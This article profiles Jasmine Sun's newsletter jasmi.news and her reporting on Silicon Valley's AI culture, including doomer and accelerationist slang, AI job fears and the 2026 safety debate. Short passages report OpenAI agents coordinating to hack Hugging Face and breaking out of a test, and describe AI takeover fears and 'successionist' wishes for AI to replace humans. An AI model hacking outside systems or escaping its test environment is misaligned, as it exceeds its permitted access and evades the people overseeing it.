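# jasmi.news: Jasmine Sun's newsletter on AI culture in Silicon Valley

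## The newsletter, its author and how she reports

jasmi.news is a newsletter about artificial intelligence and the culture of Silicon Valley. Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, publishes it on Substack, a platform that lets writers sell subscriptions to their work. It covers what AI researchers, founders and investors believe, how they talk, what they want, and how the rest of the public feels about it. Sun calls the approach an "anthropology of disruption".

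Sun started the project on 3 January 2025 with an essay called "statement of purpose". In a Bluesky post that day, Sun (2025) said she would explore what happens when new technology meets established communities and institutions. Before that, she had used the same Substack to send personal essays and reading tips every few months. AI was only part of the original plan. In *research questions*, Sun (2025) listed four subjects: new cities, privacy, the politics of technological progress, and how people adapt to AI. Three months later, in a podcast interview she republished as *notes on notes (ft. me)*, she said the newsletter had no name but her own because she did not want to commit to a single beat. Most of the newsletter is now about AI.

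According to the newsletter's "about" page, Sun publishes an essay every two weeks and spends roughly 20 to 60 hours on each. A paid subscription costs $10 a month or $70 a year and adds how-to guides, event invitations and quicker replies to email. The page gives no subscriber count. Sun also publishes an occasional podcast. My Podcast Data lists 15 episodes, most of them interviews with guests such as Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In a few others, Sun reads her own essays. The podcast reached 28th place in Apple's Canadian technology-news chart in May 2026 and 83rd in the American one. These rankings suggest a modest audience for the podcast but are little guide to how many people read the essays.

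### Career and money

Sun grew up near Seattle and studied sociology at Stanford. As a student she taught civic-technology courses and was a research intern at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jasmine Sun*. She later worked on AI policy at Mozilla. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Jasmine Sun*, she worked on *Public AI* (2024), a paper on building AI as a public good. She also co-founded Reboot, a nonprofit publication by and for people in technology, and its print magazine, *Kernel*.

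In 2021 she joined Substack, which then had fewer than 30 employees. She coached new writers, moved into product research, and ended as the product manager for the app, podcasts, video and publishing tools. In her farewell essay she wrote that she had joined as "an undercover sociologist, not a loyal worker bee". She left with enough savings for a year and no commissions. Since then she has written for *The Atlantic* and *The New York Times*. In Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion*, Kathleen Kingsbury of New York Times Opinion wrote that Sun would join the section in November 2026. She added that Sun had helped to research and edit *The A.G.I. Chronicles*, a book by the technology columnist Kevin Roose on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

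Besides subscribers, Sun names three supporters: the Reporters in Residence programme of the Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up; Emergent Ventures, a grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen; and a body called (m)otherboard. She says that no outsider has editorial oversight of the newsletter and that she belongs to no "camp", whether AI critics, effective altruists or the pro-technology side.

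Sun is independent within limits, but some of her funding and many of her introductions come from the world she covers. Jackson Dahl recounts in *Jasmine Sun is Silicon Valley's Anthropologist*, a summary of his podcast interview with her, that a house of Thiel Fellows (young people whom the investor Peter Thiel pays to build things instead of attending college) persuaded her that she could be a writer and introduced her to her first funders. No editor reviews her newsletter drafts before publication. Sun said in *notes on notes* that a factual error in the *Times* is a serious matter, whereas a blog post opens a conversation and she expects readers to help correct it.

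### From a question to a draft

Sun usually starts a piece with something she has noticed and cannot yet explain, often a joke or a fashion. According to Dahl, Sun offers editors a question instead of a thesis, tells each source that she is not fishing for a quote, and does about 25 interviews before forming a strong opinion.

Anthropology shapes what she looks for in those interviews. In Interact's *In Conversation with Jasmine Sun*, she cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who made "thick description" famous. A thick description of a gesture includes what it means to the people who make it. Her example is a story she reported for the *Times* about people in San Francisco who inject peptides, drugs bought on the grey market from Chinese factories. She first established that the practice was more than a meme, then asked users why they did it. She found that they knew the health risks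 but trusted their own community's knowledge over the American drug regulator's, and took pride in being people who make risky bets. One reader objected under the interview that most buyers cannot get insurance to pay for approved drugs. The objection is fair, since the motives of Sun's interviewees in San Francisco may be rare among buyers elsewhere.

Sun gets her access by living in the city she covers, where she goes to house parties, happy hours and conferences. She thinks it absurd that so few journalists live in a place with so much power and wealth. She has also held more systematic conversations with researchers from the leading AI companies, which she described in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, many of them in AI safety. She talks to each researcher, sometimes a friend and sometimes a stranger, off the record for an hour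 and asks for their broad views on AI. One question she asks everyone is what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades and no special interest in AI, which lets her compare answers from people with very different politics.

She then tries to reach every group with a stake in the story, including Republicans, Democrats, companies, academics and people in policy. In February and March 2026 she made two trips to Washington, largely to meet groups that had only just begun to work on AI, such as labour unions, social conservatives, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights.

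Sun checks AI companies' claims with independent experts. She told 80,000 Hours that mainstream journalists have become too reluctant to believe anything an AI company says, even about what its technology can do. She blames the cryptocurrency boom, when reporters heard grand promises that came to nothing, and says her own editors almost always ask whether a claim about AI is just marketing. She accepts that reporters should be sceptical of powerful corporations, but thinks they should still investigate the claims by asking people who gain nothing from the answer. She interviews economists with differing views, as well as company staff, about the economy. She finds that many people outside the companies are as worried as those inside that AI will help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and concludes that the danger is probably not hype.

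This works best where outsiders can examine a model themselves. It is weaker for forecasts, because outsiders may agree with a company only because they have read the same arguments. The check also needs knowledgeable people with no ties to the companies, and Sun says in the same interview that they are becoming scarcer as independent writers, policy thinkers and doctoral students leave for jobs at AI companies.

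As a last step, Sun sometimes gives a draft to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asks whether each group she has represented and quoted would consider the account fair, which she distinguishes from flattering. She has also built a more elaborate editing tool on Claude. In the newsletter post *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (Sun, 2026), she explained that she had turned her editorial taste into a list of criteria, and that the tool now points out where her reporting is thin. Asking Claude whether a draft is fair can catch a caricature before publication, but Claude's answer is only a guess at what a union organiser or a lab researcher would object to, and Anthropic is one of the companies she writes about.

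### Why study what the builders believe?

Sun justifies this kind of reporting by pointing to how few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI. She made this point to 80,000 Hours, citing pay packages of $100 million as evidence. One person's peculiar convictions can therefore determine what gets built, who may buy it and how it spreads, she argues, so anyone who wants to predict those decisions should find out what these people think.

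She gives three examples, which support the argument to different degrees. The first is the internet, whose basic protocols were designed by two researchers, one at DARPA, an American defence research agency, and one at Stanford, so that any network could connect to any other. Sun points out that one of them, Vint Cerf, said openly that he wanted a network that crossed borders, and the open design has lasted. But DARPA needed to connect several incompatible networks of its own, so openness also solved an engineering problem. The designers also didn't have to show a profit. The case shows that beliefs can matter a great deal where commercial pressure is low, but AI companies don't work under those conditions now.

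The early funding of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, is better evidence. Sun takes the story from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of its co-founder Demis Hassabis. Around 2010, DeepMind had no product or business plan and refused to commercialise its work, and venture capitalists turned it down. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund thought AGI was possible and wanted to invest millions of dollars in DeepMind, while Thiel, a co-founder of the same firm, and others thought the idea was crazy. All these investors stood to gain in the same way if DeepMind succeeded, but they disagreed about what was possible, so belief does seem to have made the difference here. It is harder to say whether that belief changed the course of AI, because another backer might have turned up a year later.

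Sun's third example is Anthropic. She credits the convictions of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the company's refusal to let its Mythos model be used for mass surveillance or autonomous robots, and for its refusal to sell to Chinese companies, even though such sales would be profitable. Turning down revenue is some evidence of sincerity, but the refusals could also help Anthropic hire by giving it a reputation for caution. Sun says later in the same interview that an executive might feign concern about safety because the best researchers care about it and would otherwise work elsewhere. Telling these explanations apart would require a case where Anthropic stood by a refusal that lost it both customers and staff.

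Another difficulty is that many of the builders Sun has interviewed believe AGI will arrive whatever they do, because if one company stops, its rivals will carry on. If they are right, their private convictions affect who builds it and perhaps how safely, but not whether it gets built. Sun disagrees, and thinks this belief in inevitability helps keep the race going. She has not always given conviction so much weight. In April 2025, talking about social media, she said in *notes on notes* that technology companies "are just the market" and supply whatever people demand. The two positions are compatible if consumer apps follow demand while a few AI laboratories are free to choose, but her argument then depends on the laboratories keeping that freedom as competition increases.

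### What readers have to take on trust

Sun's most striking material is often the hardest to check. She told 80,000 Hours about an influential figure in AI who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after AGI, and about another who cared more about what AIs would do in a thousand years than about what would happen to people next year. She withheld both names because the conversations were off the record or under the Chatham House rule, which allows listeners to repeat a remark but not to say who made it. Readers therefore cannot judge how much power these men have or whether they were joking. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that much of this talk might be a pose. Sun granted that some of it is hyperbole and described the wish to hand the future to AI as a niche view, but said she takes a meme seriously once people begin to change jobs because of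 it. That is a sensible test, though some of her evidence of such job changes is also second-hand. A friend at Berkeley told her that about half of a doctoral cohort was graduating early to join AI companies.

Sun's sample is also a problem. She meets people who live in or pass through San Francisco and who go to parties or agree to talk to her, and many of them are her friends. She has not said how many researchers she interviewed or how many declined. When she writes "most people I know in AI", she is describing her acquaintances, and a survey might get different answers from engineers who don't socialize after work or from staff at DeepMind's London offices.

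She is also a member of the scene. She belongs to Interact, a fellowship for ambitious young technologists, and the conversation with Interact was part of its admissions season. Sources speak candidly to her because they expect her to understand them, but she has something to lose if she treats them harshly. An outsider would miss much of what she hears, but might be quicker to find some of it strange. Sun noticed another drawback well before the project began. In a July 2022 essay, she wrote that a few years in Silicon Valley had made her more confident but also more calculating, so that she had begun to judge everything by its "leverage".

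### The groups she writes about

The AI safety community consists of researchers, advocates and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Many work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sun told 80,000 Hours that technical safety research is well funded and prestigious among scientists, partly because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, is among the most alarmed. She worries more about safety-minded people in journalism and policy, who have less money and fewer colleagues.

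Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its early members focused largely on global poverty, but many later decided that advanced AI threatened far more people. EA and the rationalists, an overlapping community devoted to clearer thinking, became major sources of staff and money for AI safety. 80,000 Hours grew out of EA. Ties to EA can be a liability in Washington and in newsrooms. Sun says senior media people have dismissed journalists on an AI reporting fellowship as shills for Anthropic or for Silicon Valley billionaires.

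Effective accelerationism, written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", began online in 2022, and its name plays on effective altruism. Its followers want technology, especially AI, developed as fast as possible. They believe that technological progress is good and has brought growth and prosperity, a premise Sun finds in most of Silicon Valley's tribes, including effective altruists. Unlike the other tribes, they conclude that slowing down is the real danger.

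The tech right is a political grouping of founders, investors and technology workers who moved towards the American right around the 2024 election. The investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks are prominent members. Sun took up the subject within days of starting the project, in a January 2025 post called "tech right (disambiguation)". Her opening list of research questions included "Is Trump e/acc?" The tech right and e/acc share enemies and some members, but someone who wants AI built quickly can still vote for Democrats, and a conservative can want AI regulated.

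## "Doomers" and accelerationists: the September 2025 essay on Silicon Valley slang

Sun described the clash between "doomers" and accelerationists most directly in her September 2025 essay *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, a glossary of seven terms that spread through tech Twitter that year. She used the same form in January 2026 for an essay on biohacking slang.

She borrows the idea from people who study China through its internet slang. English-language headlines stress China's industrial strength, she writes, but young people there have popularised words such as *tangping* ("lying flat", or opting out of the race to succeed) and "involution" (competition that exhausts everyone and benefits no one). San Francisco in 2025 also looked rich and confident from outside. Sun argues that most people in the industry were much less secure than they looked, and that joking let them admit it.

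### Anxiety in the slang

Someone with "agency" takes the initiative and assumes that obstacles will give way. Sun thinks the word took off because people pride themselves on whatever other beings lack, an idea she takes from the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn. Intelligence once set humans apart from animals, but by 2025 language models were beating one test of it after another, so people in tech began to prize persistence and resourcefulness instead. Sun wrote that agency was "still a human moat" and that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, could barely share a Google Doc without help.

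Those remarks are now out of date. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* reports that within a year, a large group of OpenAI agents had coordinated to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sun had acknowledged that things could change within two years.

An "NPC", or non-player character, is the opposite of a high-agency person. In video games, NPCs are characters, such as shopkeepers and villagers, who follow a script. The human NPC in Sun's parody has held the same job at a big technology company for seven years, votes Democrat without knowing why, and has no idea that AGI is coming. People who use the insult flatter themselves, since they imply that they have seen the future and will be ready for it.

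"Taste" is the gift of knowing what is worth making once machines can make anything. The investor Marc Andreessen has said it makes venture capital the one job AI can't automate. Sun is sceptical. She thinks taste comes from thousands of hours of practice, and that AI may soon have more of it than most people because it learns from the work of those who practised. "996" is a Chinese term for working from 9am to 9pm, six days a week, and San Francisco startups have begun to boast of doing so. Sun believes some of them, but suspects most of the boasting is for show. She compares it to the sociologist Max Weber's account of Protestants who worked hard to prove that God had already saved them.

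Her reading is plausible but hard to test. She notes that a few people in tech were already saying "high-agency" in the mid-2010s, so AI can explain why the word spread but not where it came from. Some of her best scenes show people comparing themselves with richer neighbours, which happens in any boom and has little to do with AI. An investor told her that earning $180,000 a year made her "lower class", and a young man was ashamed that his OpenAI bonus would be $300,000 when others were getting $1 million. The clearest evidence of fear about AI itself is the entry on the "permanent underclass", a half-joking phrase for people whom automation would leave permanently poor.

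### Why "doomer" ranks so low

"Decel", short for "decelerationist", sounds like "incel", a term for a resentful man who can't find a sexual partner. Sun admires the coinage and says people use it against anyone who wants any regulation of technology. "Doomer", for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, was in use in Washington by the time she wrote. Lobbyists for the chip maker Nvidia were accusing supporters of export controls of "doomer science fiction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had announced in August 2025 that the doomers were wrong. Nvidia wanted to sell chips abroad and Sacks opposed heavy regulation, so their use of the word is weak evidence of what ordinary tech workers think.

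Sun thinks both insults have force because all the Valley's warring tribes share three beliefs. The first is that technology drives historical progress, from economic growth to social liberalism to national power, and that a society that stops leading in it will decline. Anyone who believes this will see a pause in AI development as dangerous in itself. The second is that success depends on brilliant individuals, who must be free from bureaucratic or collective control. A mandatory safety audit is that kind of control, because it lets an official overrule a founder. The third is that markets are the best system ever created for innovating, finding the truth and allocating talent. Many arguments for slowing AI down start from the opposite view, that competition pushes companies to release systems before they are safe.

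A doomer goes against all three beliefs, and Sun concludes that a doomer is "the lowest-status thing a person can be". She writes the passage largely in the voice of people who use the insult, mocking hunger strikers outside AI labs as too soft to last two weeks. Her irony makes it hard to tell how much she is reporting a ranking that people in tech really apply and how much she is parodying their bravado.

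Her explanation also describes the insult more accurately than the people it targets. In *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), an episode of *The Atlantic*'s podcast *Galaxy Brain*, Sun said that many early AI researchers were more worried than excited, and entered the field to understand superhuman intelligence before it could kill everyone. Such people don't doubt the power of technology. They disagree with accelerationists about AI, but "doomer" makes them sound hostile to technology in general.

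The accelerationists Sun described to 80,000 Hours imagine that doomers would have blocked the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone farming. They reason that every wave of technology has caused disruption but left people better off, so a small chance of harm is a poor reason to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer and a founder of the rationalist community, argues that AI is different. In Sun's summary to Galaxy Brain, he expects a superhuman AI to acquire goals that its makers don't understand, and thinks humanity will get only one attempt at building it safely. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people could correct a mistake. Factories and cars killed people, but societies had time to make them safer, and they would not have that time with AI if Yudkowsky is right.

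Sun tended to think there would be time. She told the podcast in February 2026 that classic doomerism had waned because AI was improving in fits and starts and spreading slowly, and that ChatGPT "is not escaping its cage". Within months, the Hugging Face attack made that remark look out of date. The attack was far from the takeover that Yudkowsky fears, but the agents had broken out of a test, as the technology commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) mentions in *Some of All Fears*.

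The safety side has been condescending too. Sun recalled on the podcast that safety people would roll their eyes when she raised job losses as a worry, because unemployment is not extinction. She thought they had since become more willing to work with people who worry about jobs, because both groups want AI to slow down.

Sun jokes in the essay that safety people wish they had a slur "half as sticky" as "doomer", though she doesn't explain why nobody has come up with one. A likely reason is that the obvious accusation is recklessness, which many founders would take as a compliment.

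### Vice signalling and careers

Sun calls courting that kind of disapproval "vice signalling", which means winning attention or status by advertising that one does something others think wrong. In the 80,000 Hours interview of June 2026, she gave the examples of Mechanize, a startup that promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything". She had told Galaxy Brain that the style owes a lot to Donald Trump, whose rise taught founders that attention matters more than approval.

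Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, asked how "doomer" could be such a shameful label when the heads of AI companies openly discuss catastrophe. Sun replied that she had mainly meant investors and startups, which still make up most of the tech industry. She said the stigma is weaker at frontier labs because many people there hold doomers' views themselves. Sun studies the builders' beliefs because so few people can build the most advanced AI. Those people work at the frontier labs, so this is a large concession.

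She thinks the stigma still matters because it affects young people's career choices. If caution looks timid and a startup like Mechanize looks daring, fewer of them will choose safety work over "capabilities", which means making models more powerful. She gives no figures for how many people ridicule has put off. Its effect would be hard to separate from that of money, since capabilities work pays extremely well.

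The insult has done more obvious damage in politics. Sun told 80,000 Hours that it comes mostly from the tech right, which has tied AI safety to "woke" identity politics and to earlier attempts to regulate technology over discrimination, civil rights and labour. She said Andreessen and Sacks use the label most loosely and have persuaded many on the American right that being interested in AI safety is the same as wanting Facebook to censor conservatives. The two causes share little beyond a willingness to restrict technology companies, but the comparison lets opponents of regulation dismiss a safety proposal without discussing the risk it addresses.

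In journalism, the mockery comes from people who distrust the companies. Sun said that reporters who worry about existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity) look to their colleagues like dupes of the industry's "doomer hype". She also accused *Politico* of running stories that hunted for AI policy staff with links to effective altruist fellowships, so that others could discredit them. Asking who pays the people who advise lawmakers is ordinary political reporting, so those stories are weaker evidence of stigma than the ridicule Sun has heard herself. A reporter who worries about existential risk could lose standing with both the right, which takes "doomer" as a demand for more regulation, and the press, which takes it as advertising for the companies.

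### A Trump supporter with regrets

Sun, who calls herself a liberal, has also tried to understand the tech right from the inside. In June 2025 the newsletter published "fit to rule", her interview with an anonymous startup founder who had supported Trump in 2024 and regretted it. When she announced it on Bluesky, Sun wrote that she wanted to complicate the idea of a "tech right". She quoted the founder as saying that talk of "burn it to the ground" had excited him until he began to see what the phrase meant.

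Sun told Galaxy Brain that many other founders who backed Trump had told her they admired him less for his policies than as a founder and operator, a man with delusional self-confidence who had remade the Republican Party in his own image. They were applying the "high-agency" ideal from her glossary to politics. This may help explain how a founder could cheer for demolition before considering what would be demolished, though the example of one man who regretted his vote doesn't show how founders without regrets were thinking.

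By February 2026 Sun thought that much of the tech right was embarrassed or in retreat. Business leaders disliked the tariffs and the new limits on H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The government had also departed from free-market policy by taking a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel. Few of the disappointed returned to the Democrats, and Sun said many now present themselves as nonpartisan supporters of progress instead. She found Andreessen largely honest about why he had left the Democrats: the Biden administration pursued antitrust cases and rules for AI and cryptocurrency, while employees demanded a say in what their companies built. In her account, Silicon Valley's leaders will tolerate high taxes but hate being told how to run a company.

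In a January 2025 jasmi.news post on the tech right, Sun had already wondered whether "accel/decel", a division over attitudes to speed, was more important than left and right. She found that traditional conservatives criticised the tech right in nearly the same terms as left-wing critics did, with both accusing it of accepting harm to society for the sake of growth. She told readers to treat the post with about 50% confidence.

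The label "decel" can cover both religious conservatives and left-wing regulators, who want very different societies. Sun made a similar complaint about people who favour acceleration in general. She wrote that they seldom say which inventions they want more of, and that pursuing speed alone would bring sports gambling and killer drones as readily as solar energy. She advised them to describe the society they hoped to build, because "you can't bulldoze decels into compliance".

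### People who would let AI take over

Doomers and most accelerationists at least agree that the future should go well for humans. Sun has met influential people in AI who don't mind if humans lose control, or would prefer it. She calls these rare views "successionist-lite", after the idea that AI should succeed humanity.

Sun met the man who worried that "the monkeys" would still be in charge at a conference workshop, and he thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans did. The other man, who was more curious about what AIs would do in a thousand years, told her on a walk that people without work might spend their lives in virtual-reality headsets, watching entertainment generated to suit them. He said they would have no power but be very happy. He compared this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imagined device that gives its user any pleasure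 they like, though Nozick devised it to argue that most people want more from life than pleasant feelings.

Sun gives two reasons for this indifference. Some people think the more intelligent species has the better claim to the future, while others find the AIs' prospects more interesting. Both attitudes worry her because safety policy depends on people agreeing that humans should stay in control of their governments. Someone who rejects that premise has no reason to want better safeguards against losing control.

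Qureshi suspected that such talk was "posturing, edgy humour, irony" and asked whether Sun was treating an aesthetic choice as a set of beliefs. Sun replied that jokes let people voice fears that feel taboo, and that young workers had told her they took jobs at AI labs because they feared being trapped in a permanent underclass. According to a friend of hers at Berkeley, some doctoral students there were even choosing dissertation topics to suit the labs. Sun conceded that money might explain some of this.

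Her reply is persuasive about the underclass joke, because she can name a decision that people say it influenced. It also gives some support to her worry about "doomer", since ridicule can affect a career choice in the same way. It is much weaker on the successionists, since Sun gives no example of anyone who designed a system, funded a company or blocked a safeguard because they wanted AI to replace humans. Without one, Qureshi's explanation fits those two conversations about as well as hers.

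### "Doomer" after September 2026

A year after the essay, fear of AI had become much more respectable. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to pace the technology's development, according to BetaKit. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, counted 159 million views of Coxon's post and described existential risk as a former fringe obsession that everyone was now discussing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* led its 15 September issue, AISN #81, with the resignation.

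Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown in a September essay, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He followed it on 30 November with "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The second essay also proposed laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself among Amodei's principles, and adds that OpenAI wants to pace development too.

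Amodei is a decel by the definition in Sun's glossary, which covers anyone who wants any regulation at all. He is also one of the most powerful people in the industry, so the label can't be as ruinous as it sounded in 2025. His way of arguing still fits her explanation of the stigma. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei feels obliged to begin his essays with AI's great potential. That opening reassures readers who believe in progress that Amodei does too. He also has the credential of having built a company, which a hunger striker outside that company lacks.

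People on the political right also still use the insult. On 16 September an X account linked to the Department of War posted that America "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", as Mathur (2026) reported in *P(doom)*. Trump joined a technology conference by phone that month to calm the public's fears, but Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, thought the call had the opposite effect.

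Press critics have changed their argument more than their conclusion. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepted that the researchers sounding the alarm were sincere and not just engaged in marketing, but saw no reason for anyone else to believe them, since nearly all of the safety community belongs to the rationalist movement. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Sharp called the alarm of those ten days "absurd and irresponsible", although he thought anxiety about AI was rational. More people now share Coxon's fears, but a journalist who does can still expect colleagues to question their judgement.

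Most of the people who spoke out in the autumn work at frontier labs, where Sun had said in June that the stigma was weak. Their openness is therefore little evidence of how investors and startup founders behave, and she found the stigma strongest among those groups. A founder raising money from Andreessen's firm may still have good reason to keep quiet, even though a researcher at Anthropic can now call for a slowdown and have the chief executive agree.

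## Job fears and public anger: the April 2026 essays on the "permanent underclass" and AI populism

Sun's most ambitious piece of reporting is about the "permanent underclass", the gloomiest entry in her 2025 glossary. *The New York Times* published it on 30 April 2026 as "Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass", and it also circulated as *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026). The essay covers what the people building AI expect to happen to everyone else's work. Two weeks earlier, jasmi.news had published an essay on the growing public anger at AI, some of it violent.

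### From a joke to a forecast

Sun writes in the *Times* that "underclass" caught on in the United States in the 1960s as a word for factory workers whom postwar automation had left behind. "Permanent underclass" began as an inside joke in San Francisco, according to City Journal. In a popular meme, people posted how many months were left to escape the permanent underclass, based on how soon they expected AI to do almost all work. Executives then took up the idea. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI might create an "underclass" of unemployed or badly paid people, starting with those of "lower intellectual ability".

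According to the theory behind the joke, workers can bargain for wages as long as companies need them. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply, people who own capital can rent machine labour and grow richer, while everyone else lives on welfare and has no way to become an owner. The years before that are therefore the last in which anyone can get rich by working. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder who dropped out of Stanford, told Sun that this year was a human's "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

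Sun doesn't believe the full theory, and writes that most economists and AI experts don't either. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview with the China scholar Rory Truex, she called the phrase a meme and hyperbole. She is more worried by a milder belief she found almost everywhere in the industry, that AI will by default increase inequality and make it harder to move up.

### What researchers would tell a 17-year-old

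The *Times* essay grew partly out of Sun's off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs. She also conducted more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists and policy people over two and a half months, according to her May newsletter post *notes on AI, labor, and China*.

Sun asks everyone what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all of the researchers said they had no idea. She told 80,000 Hours that libertarians and leftists gave much the same answer. They called it a scary time, doubted that many jobs would be left, and thought the teenager was caught in a "painful transition".

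Sun's sources were gloomier in private, which suggests that such talk is not just marketing meant to make a product sound powerful enough to replace millions of workers. She writes that they "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". She also told Truex that the warnings can't have been good for business, because Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both toned down their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. This argument is weaker, since private investors may well have liked the idea of software that replaces employees, and the two men may have changed their message to please a different audience.

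The researchers may be sincere, but Sun thinks most of them overestimate how easily other jobs can be automated, because software is the only work they have ever done. Programming is unusually easy for AI to learn because the internet is full of example code, most of what a programmer needs to know is already on the computer, and running a program quickly shows whether it works. Few of those things are true of nursing or sales.

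### Why they build it anyway

Sun told 80,000 Hours that if she believed a technology would displace millions of workers and had perhaps a 10% chance of killing everyone, she probably wouldn't build it. She says such beliefs about AI are not unusual among lab researchers, so she asked them why they keep building it.

Most talked about the benefits they hope AI will bring: curing all diseases, making goods very cheap and freeing people from demeaning jobs. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (Silver, 2026), an interview with the election forecaster Nate Silver, Sun recalled people arguing that a 50% chance of living forever outweighs a 20% chance that everyone dies. She objected that most people would refuse the bet and that nobody has asked them. Many may not want the life of leisure that researchers look forward to. Sun says that a universal basic income, which would pay for it, polls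 badly because most Americans want to work.

Other researchers resorted to the belief that AGI is inevitable, and reasoned that a careful person might do more good by staying. The founders of Mechanize go further and argue that since full automation is coming anyway, the only choice is whether to speed it up. That doesn't follow, because if the timing is still open, a slower arrival would give workers longer to adjust.

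Many also wanted a financial stake. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that people think there will be few chances to make money later, and will take jobs they find distasteful. Sun worries most about this reason, because hardly anyone can escape the underclass by getting a job at OpenAI. It also makes the other answers harder to judge, because a researcher whose savings are in lab shares has a motive to believe that AI is inevitable and will turn out well. An interview can't show whether the belief or the shares came first.

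### Worried companies, few commitments

Sun found the same mixture of worry and self-interest in the companies. In 2021 Altman proposed heavy taxes on land and on AI companies' shares, to stop most people from ending up worse off. Several sources told Sun that after the lobbyist Chris Lehane joined OpenAI in 2024, he and his team gave low priority to research that might look bad, including long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told her he wanted economists to inform policy instead of doing "niche" academic work. In an April 2026 white paper, OpenAI suggested a 32-hour work week and a public fund to give every citizen a stake in AI companies, but the company would not give Sun an example of a bill it supported.

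Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Sun that AI could pay for many more teachers and nurses, at higher wages. When she asked whether the company's new policy institute would lobby for this, he called advocacy "the end of a very, very long chain of work". Anthropic has, however, given $20 million to a political group backing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who wants to tax AI and pay the proceeds to Americans. A campaign group partly funded by OpenAI's president spent more than $2 million on advertisements against him.

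### How many jobs?

So far, Sun's reporting supports a narrower fear than the one she heard at the labs. She writes in the *Times* that employment is already declining for young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service. In her May newsletter post, she adds that demand is rising for senior engineers but falling for juniors, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is better than the juniors but not yet better than the seniors. This looks more like employers hiring fewer beginners than like mass layoffs. One exception is the payments company Block, which laid off nearly half its staff in March. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, pointed to what coding agents could now do. But the overall pattern fits the researchers' worry about the 17-year-old better than their expectation of mass job losses within a few years, though it is still very early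 in that period.

Sun's own forecast, which she gave in *notes on AI, labor, and China* with about 50% confidence, roughly matches this evidence. She expects layoffs and hiring freezes among software engineers, customer support staff, graphic designers and copywriters, but not a "mass jobs apocalypse". She thinks new graduates and older workers will suffer most.

In the same post, Sun answered more hopeful people such as Altman, who had said that AI should help workers instead of replacing them. She replied that the same image generator can help a senior designer try out ideas and replace the junior who used to draw the illustrations for the company blog. The employer decides which happens, and OpenAI has little say.

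The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz relied on the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often buy so much more of something when it gets cheaper that total spending on it rises. By that logic, cheaper software would mean more work for programmers. Sun accepts that demand may grow, but points out that higher demand creates jobs only if making software still requires people. AI might learn the new tasks faster than workers can retrain. Her reply is good if AI keeps improving quickly in many fields at once, which the optimists doubt.

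The *Times* columnist Ezra Klein thought people would pay more for human contact as machines took over other work. Sun replied that she had stopped seeing her therapist and talked to Claude more after the therapist doubled her rate. One freelancer's experience is weak evidence about the whole economy, but it shows that people can value human help and still be unable to afford it.

Her most convincing point, which doesn't depend on any of these forecasts, is a warning she quotes from the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey that in economics "the short run can be a lifetime". A steelworker who lost a job at 50 gained little from the hospital jobs that came later, even if the national figures recovered.

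### The AI populists

After hearing complaints about AI in Washington in February 2026, Sun concluded in *my week with the AI populists* that the industry had all the money and its opponents had all the people. Some of the complaints were about jobs, but data centres came up more often than anything else. She spent a morning in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has about one data centre for every two square miles, and saw them looming over back gardens, schools and a 300-year-old cemetery. She had gone there thinking that the benefits of such infrastructure justified its ugliness, but left understanding why the neighbours hated it.

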